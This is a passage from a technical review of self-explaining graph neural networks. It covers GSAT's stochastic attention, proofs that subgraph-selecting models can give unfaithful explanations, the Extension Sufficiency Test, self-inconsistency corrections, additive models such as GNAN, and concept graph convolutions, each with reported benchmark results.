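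Kor Sade and colleagues tested the system on STaRK-Prime, a set of questions about a biomedical knowledge graph. The table shows the share of questions whose first answer was correct, with smaller and larger retrieved graphs.

| Encoder | One-step retrieval | Multi-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| GCN | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| GIN | 0.292 | 0.341 |
| Additive | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| Additive, with only the 25 top-scoring nodes as context | 0.257 | 0.212 |

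The additive encoder was about as accurate as GAT and GCN, but clearly less accurate than GIN on the larger graphs. Kor Sade and colleagues did not report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Keeping only the top-scoring nodes lowered accuracy by 28% on the larger graphs. To find out why, Kor Sade and colleagues examined a question about medications that act on the protein MAPK1. Three of the 200 nodes, all proteins, held about 60% of the total score. Without the low-scoring nodes between them, such as drug classes and pathways, the graph split into separate pieces. The researchers conclude that these bridge nodes matter for reasoning even though they contribute little to the encoder's output.

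They did not rule out a simpler explanation. The correct answers should be medications, but the top three nodes are proteins, so cutting the list to 25 may also have removed correct answers. Restoring only the bridge nodes, or comparing with 25 nodes chosen at random, would help separate the two effects. Either way, an exact score for the encoder was a poor guide to what the whole system needed, because the language model also read the text.

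## Models that select a subgraph and predict from it

Attention weights often fail as explanations because a model can give a relation a small weight and still depend on it. Some self-explaining models try to prevent this by first selecting part of the graph and then predicting from that part, so the selection should contain everything the prediction depends on.

### Extractor and classifier

Such a model has two components. An extractor $e$ reads the whole graph $G$ and gives each edge or node a score between 0 and 1. The high-scoring parts form a subgraph $R$, and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from it:

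$$R = e(G), \qquad \hat{y} = g(R).$$

These models train the extractor and classifier together, so the classifier learns from selected subgraphs. This reduces the out-of-distribution problem of post-hoc explainers. But the extractor still reads the whole graph, so its choice of subgraph can carry information that the subgraph does not contain.

### GSAT step by step

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced a model of this type called GSAT. In training, it processes each graph in four steps:

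1. A message-passing network computes an embedding for every node of the full graph.
2. For each edge, a small network takes the embeddings of the two end nodes and outputs a probability $p_{uv}$.
3. The model keeps each edge with probability $p_{uv}$ and drops it otherwise. It uses a smooth approximation of this random draw so that gradient descent still works.
4. The same message-passing network runs on the remaining graph $G_S$, and a final layer predicts the label.

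The loss adds an information penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_{(u,v) \in E} c(p_{uv}), \qquad c(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

The function $c$ is the penalty on a single edge, $r$ is a default probability, usually 0.7, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The value of $c$ is 0 when the edge's probability is 0.7, 0.36 when it is 1, and 1.20 when it is 0. If an edge does not help the prediction, its probability tends to settle near 0.7, and the model drops it at random about 30% of the time. If dropping an edge would cause errors, raising its probability towards 1 is worth the penalty. The explanation consists of the edges with probabilities close to 1.

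Unlike a GAT's attention weights, these probabilities do not have to sum to one within a neighbourhood, and each edge has a single probability that applies throughout the classifier. Most importantly, GSAT deletes edges at random, so the model's predictions suffer if it relies on an edge without raising that edge's probability. But the classifier still receives about 70% of the edges outside the explanation, so GSAT does not strictly predict from its explanation alone.

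Miao and colleagues compared GSAT's edge rankings with reference explanations. For the molecules in Mutag, these were the NO₂ and NH₂ groups known to cause mutations. The table gives AUCs in per cent.

| Data set | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 62.0 | 60.9 | 99.6 |
| Planted houses and rings | 67.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 59.0 | 69.3 | 83.4 |

The two post-hoc explainers had scored higher in an earlier study, where PGExplainer reached 87.3 on Mutag, but GSAT's scores are higher than those too. GSAT was about as accurate as GIN, the unrestricted model it was built on, with 96.2% against 95.7% on the digits. It was much more accurate on Spurious-Motif, a data set in which a planted shape determines the class, but each shape usually appears with a particular type of background graph during training. On test data without this link, GSAT classified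 52.7% of the graphs correctly and GIN 39.9%.

The random draws were important for these results. On Spurious-Motif, when Miao and colleagues used the probabilities directly as weights, the explanation AUC fell from 79.8 to 59.6 and accuracy fell from 51.9% to 40.3%. They infer that ordinary attention, such as GAT's, may not give good explanations. However, they tested GSAT without its random draws, not a GAT. The AUC also fell less with a stronger underlying network, only from 83.3 to 79.7.

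All these AUCs measure plausibility. For faithfulness, Miao and colleagues prove that if one subgraph determines the label and the label determines the subgraph, then selecting that subgraph is an optimal solution to the objective that GSAT approximates. Their theorem does not rule out other optimal solutions.

### What the smallest sufficient subgraph guarantees

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that, for GSAT and several similar models, the loss is lowest exactly when every explanation is the smallest subgraph that has the same label as the full graph. The proof assumes that the model is always correct, that it selects each edge either fully or not at all, and that the classifier gives the true label for any graph, including fragments.

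Even under these ideal conditions, an explanation can be ambiguous. For example, a triangle satisfies both the rule "the graph has an edge" and the rule "every node has a neighbour". For either rule, the smallest subgraph that still satisfies it is a single edge, so the explanation does not show which rule the model follows.

A prime implicant is a stricter kind of explanation that must keep the prediction the same whichever other parts of the original graph are added back. One edge is still enough for the first rule. For the second, adding back the triangle's third node without its edges breaks the rule, so the prime implicant must contain two edges. Prime implicants are therefore more informative, but they can be very large and finding them can take exponential time.

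The smallest subgraph is also a prime implicant when a positive label means that the graph contains a particular shape. Labels work this way in many benchmarks and some questions about molecules, so selecting a subgraph suits them well. Even then, the subgraph may fail a test of necessity if the graph contains a second copy of the shape.

For tasks that depend on more than shapes, the 2025 paper proposes adding a second, readable model to handle the node features, so that the model that selects the subgraph can rely mainly on the graph's structure.

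### Perfect accuracy with a false explanation

The classifier only has to correctly label the fragments that the extractor selects, and training can turn those fragments into a code for the label. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with graphs of randomly connected red and blue nodes. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have no edges and reveal nothing about the label.

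Suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes but selects only the green or the violet one.

| Graph | Extractor selects | Classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 20 blue, 1 green, 1 violet | green node | negative |
| 20 red, 30 blue, 1 green, 1 violet | violet node | positive |

The classifier needs only the colour of the selected node, and the model is always correct. Yet its explanation for the second graph is a violet node that is also present in the first. The extractor does the counting, and the explanation omits all the nodes it counted. Swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier would give another model that is always correct but has the opposite explanations.

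Azzolin and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the label is a fixed function of the graph and every graph contains the same set of distinguishable nodes, one for each class. An extractor and classifier that use those nodes as a code for the label then reach the lowest possible loss in GSAT and four other models, provided the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections. In GSAT, each fully selected node adds 0.36 to the penalty when $r$ is 0.7, before multiplying by $\beta$, so the green node alone adds 0.36 while a faithful explanation with 30 red nodes adds 10.7. Penalising larger explanations can therefore favour the unfaithful one.

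A second theorem extends the result to larger subgraphs that do not appear in every graph. Both theorems show that the losses permit false explanations, not that training will produce them.

### Why common tests miss these explanations

The usual measures, Fid- and Fid+, can both give the green node a good score. When the model receives only that node, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays negative. The explanation therefore looks sufficient. It also looks necessary, because without the green node the classifier lacks its signal and its output becomes uncertain. In a sense the node is necessary, since the classifier does use it, which is why Azzolin and colleagues consider necessity tests unsuitable for finding such failures.

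Other tests fail because their changes don't affect the model's prediction. Deleting random edges has no effect on a model that counts nodes. Replacing the part of the graph outside the selected subgraph with the same part of another graph from the same class usually leaves the same colour in the majority.

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which considers every graph between the explanation and the full input:

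$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big).$$

The function $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. In practice, the test keeps the explanation, removes about half of the other nodes and half of the remaining edges at random, and runs the whole model again. It repeats this 50 times and takes the largest change. If the prediction changes, something outside the explanation must have affected it.

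Azzolin and colleagues compared the tests on a set of deliberately planted false explanations. The table shows the share of these that each test rejected for GSAT.

| Data | Fid- | Fid+ | Random edge removal | Swap with another graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12% | 15% | 11% | 3% | 49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65% | 38% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21% | 5% | 70% | 99% | 94% |
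| Short texts | 51% | 19% | 14% | 7% | 62% |

EST was the most consistent of these tests, but it still missed about half of the false explanations for coloured nodes. Many of these misses probably occurred because EST deletes nodes at random. With 30 red and 20 blue nodes, removing each with a probability of one half leaves more blue nodes than red about 6% of the time, so 50 attempts will probably find such a case. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance is only a few in a million per attempt. Allowing many more attempts raised the share of false explanations rejected to only about 65%. A search that deliberately removed nodes of one colour would find such cases much faster.

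A test that rejected every explanation would also score well in this table. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues used models whose explanations contained all the information needed for the task. EST rejected between 1% and 7% of these explanations, while the swap test rejected between 35% and 93%. The swap test's high scores on digits and molecules are therefore weaker evidence that it can identify bad explanations.

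EST can also reject a faithful explanation, since a prediction may change only because the reduced graph is unlike anything in training. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a false explanation. EST also cannot detect unnecessary parts of an explanation, so one that includes the entire graph always passes, although it explains nothing.

### False explanations after ordinary training

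Azzolin and colleagues then trained the models with their normal losses and chose settings that favour small explanations. They compared GSAT with SMGNN, which directly penalises the share of the graph it selects. The table shows accuracy and the share of explanations that EST rejected.

| Data | GSAT accuracy | GSAT rejected | SMGNN accuracy | SMGNN rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 100.0% | 59.3% | 98.9% | 86.8% |
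| Handwritten digits | 94.7% | 2.4% | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Molecules | 80.6% | 64.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| Short texts | 84.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.3% |

On handwritten digits, SMGNN classified 87% of the images correctly but highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On the coloured nodes, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes without special training.

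The settings may account for part of this contrast. On the digits, SMGNN's penalty on explanation size was 100 times as large as in the researchers' standard setup, while GSAT's settings were unchanged. SMGNN's 99.5% therefore shows what can happen under a large size penalty, but not how often it happens in general. The large penalty cannot be the whole reason, because EST also rejected most of the explanations that GSAT produced for molecules and coloured nodes under its standard settings.

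The results for molecules appear to conflict with the AUC of 99.6 that Miao and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different networks, and Azzolin and colleagues scored atoms instead of bonds. Removing half of a molecule can produce something chemically unrealistic, so some of the rejections may be mistaken. But in the examples Azzolin and colleagues inspected, the highlighted parts were single atoms that reveal little about the class, rather than the groups chemists would expect.

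A low rejection rate can also be misleading. GSAT had a rate of zero on short texts because it selected the entire text. SMGNN's rate of 4.3% is more informative because the model mostly highlighted emotional words.

The model DIR always selects a fixed share of the graph, so the theorems do not cover it. When Azzolin and colleagues reduced this share from 60% to 10% on the short texts, DIR highlighted punctuation and common words such as "the", yet its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Fixing the share of the graph that a model selects therefore does not prevent the problem either.

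### Explanations that change on a second pass

If a selected subgraph contains the evidence for a prediction, the model should select the same parts when given that subgraph as input. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, studied why models often don't. On graphs with planted shapes, edges in the shape generally kept their scores on the second pass, while some other edges' scores changed considerably.

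The immediate cause is message passing. The extractor computes an edge's score from the embeddings of its two end nodes, which depend on the surrounding edges. The first explanation weakens some of those edges, and this changes the embeddings and therefore the scores. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model learns a stable signal marking some edges as important or unimportant, while the scores of the rest depend mainly on their surroundings.

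To test this idea, they measured whether an edge's score changed more when its neighbours' scores changed more. With a weak penalty on explanation size, this was mainly true of unimportant edges. As the penalty grew, the scores of important edges also began to change with those of their neighbours. At the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 81%, from 95–97% under weak penalties. This fits the hypothesis, but the experiment did not directly identify the proposed signals inside the model.

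Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the scores. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ on the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ on the second, its new score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a new score of 0.36. An edge that falls only from 0.8 to 0.75 gets 0.76 and moves ahead of it. The correction needs no retraining and adds about 4–6% to the computation. Tai and colleagues report consistently better explanations across several models and data sets.

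A consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. In the coloured-node example, the extractor selects the green node again when it receives only that node, even though the explanation is false. The correction helps when scores depend on accidental context, but not when the extractor's selection consistently encodes the label.

### Additive models

Another approach is to make the whole computation simple enough to read, so there is no hidden step that an explanation could leave out. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, introduced GNAN, which predicts the label of node $i$ with a sum:

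$$\hat{y}_i = \sigma\left(\sum_k \sum_j \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\, \rho\Big(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\Big)\, f_k(x_{jk})\right).$$

The distance $d_{ij}$, the number $n_{ij}$ of nodes at that distance and the learned function $\rho$ work as in the additive encoder of Kor Sade and colleagues. GNAN learns a separate function $f_k$ for each feature, and $x_{jk}$ is feature $k$ of node $j$. For a yes-or-no label, the final function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. For a whole graph, the model sums the nodes' totals before applying $\sigma$.

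In the five-paper graph, suppose "neural" contributes +1 and "genetic" contributes −1, and the distance function is 1 for the paper itself, 1.5 for its neighbours, 0.25 at distance 2 and 0 beyond that. Paper 2, which contains the word "genetic" but is about neural networks, then receives these contributions.

| Source | Word | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 2 itself | genetic | 0 | −1 |
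| Paper 1 | neural | 1 | 0.75 |
| Paper 3 | neural | 1 | 0.75 |
| Paper 4 | genetic | 2 | −0.25 |
| Paper 5 | genetic | 3 | 0 |

The total is 0.25, so the model correctly predicts the class "neural networks", with a probability of 0.56. The same functions classify the other four papers correctly. Unlike attention weights, the contributions can be negative, and the model computes its prediction from their sum.

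The drawback is that features cannot interact. A nitrogen atom's contribution depends on its own type and its position in the molecule, but not on whether its neighbours are oxygen or hydrogen. The model therefore cannot learn that nitrogen is dangerous specifically as part of a nitro group. It also treats all atoms of the same type at the same distance alike.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared GNAN with six less restricted models on 13 tasks, and GNAN ranked first or second on nine. The table shows six of these tasks. The numbers are accuracies in per cent, except for Tolokers, a network of crowdworkers, where they are AUCs.

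| Data set | GNAN | GATv2 | Graph transformer | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 85.7 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 86.0 |
| Tolokers | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Cora | 81.1 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| PubMed | 86.9 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Mutagenicity | 72.2 | 72.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| NCI1 | 76.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |

These results suggest that many common benchmarks need little interaction between features. One exception among the six is NCI1, a set of chemical compounds on which GNAN scores 3.6 points below the best model.

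Reddy, Saketh and Chandran obtained much lower accuracy for GNAN, 50.9% on NCI1 and 75.1% on PubMed, in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*. The experimental setup probably explains part of the difference, because other models also scored lower in their tests, including GAT, which reached only 66.1% on NCI1. But GNAN was 15 points behind GAT there, while Bechler-Speicher and colleagues had found it less than four points behind GATv2. GNAN's accuracy may therefore depend heavily on its training.

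GNAN also needs the distances between all pairs of nodes, which takes a lot of computing resources for large graphs. Reddy and colleagues propose a lighter additive model that first combines each feature over nearby nodes, with one learned weight for each number of steps. In an example with 100 features, it has 168 times fewer parameters. It reached 72.1% on a large network of products for which GNAN ran out of memory, though GAT reached 79.5%. They note that their model still ignores interactions between features and is less suited to heterophilous graphs.

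An exact account of an additive model can still be hard to read. A single figure can show all of GNAN for the molecules in Mutagenicity, because there are only 14 atom types. Cora, with 1,433 words and seven topics, would require about 10,000 curves.

The account also describes the model rather than the chemistry. In GNAN, nitrogen slightly lowered the predicted risk that a molecule causes mutations, while in the model of Reddy and colleagues it was among the atoms that raised that risk most. Both accounts can be correct about their own models, because the two models combine information from the graph differently.

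### Message passing between concepts

*Concept Graph Convolutions* keeps message passing but makes the node embeddings easier to read. After every layer, a softmax turns each node's embedding into degrees of membership in a set of concepts. The next layer computes attention from these memberships and mixes it with the fixed coefficients of a GCN:

$$w_{ij} = (1-\gamma)\,c_{ij} + \gamma\,\alpha_{ij}.$$

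The learned number $\gamma$ shows how much of each edge weight comes from attention. The standard version also passes on ordinary embeddings, while a "pure" version uses only the concept memberships. The table compares their accuracy with that of GCN and GAT.

| Data set | Standard | Pure | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 47.1% |
| BA-Community | 69.6% | 82.7% | 70.6% | 65.9% |
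| Grid-House | 55.4% | 55.5% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4% | 77.7% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6% | 84.8% | 73.0% | 48.1% |

The concept models did well overall, but the comparison favored them. The researchers added a softmax to the GCN and GAT so that they could extract concepts from those models too, and this may have lowered the models' accuracy. The GAT was also at a disadvantage on data sets such as BA-Shapes, where all nodes start with identical features, because taking a weighted average of identical features leaves them identical.

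Training encouraged the models to rely on attention by pulling $\gamma$ towards 0.8, but $\gamma$ stayed below 0.4 in most layers of the standard version on four of the five node-classification data sets, where the labels depend largely on the graph's structure. This makes the attention weights less informative. For one node at the bottom of a house in BA-Shapes, the pure version gave attention weights of 0.48 and 0.34 to two neighbours in the house and 0.18 to a neighbour outside it. These values look sensible, but $\gamma$ was only 0.10, so the difference between 0.48 and 0.18 changed the final edge weights by just 0.03. All three neighbours also had the same concept memberships, so dividing the attention differently among them would not have changed the result. The paper advises caution in reading attention scores when $\gamma$ is this low.
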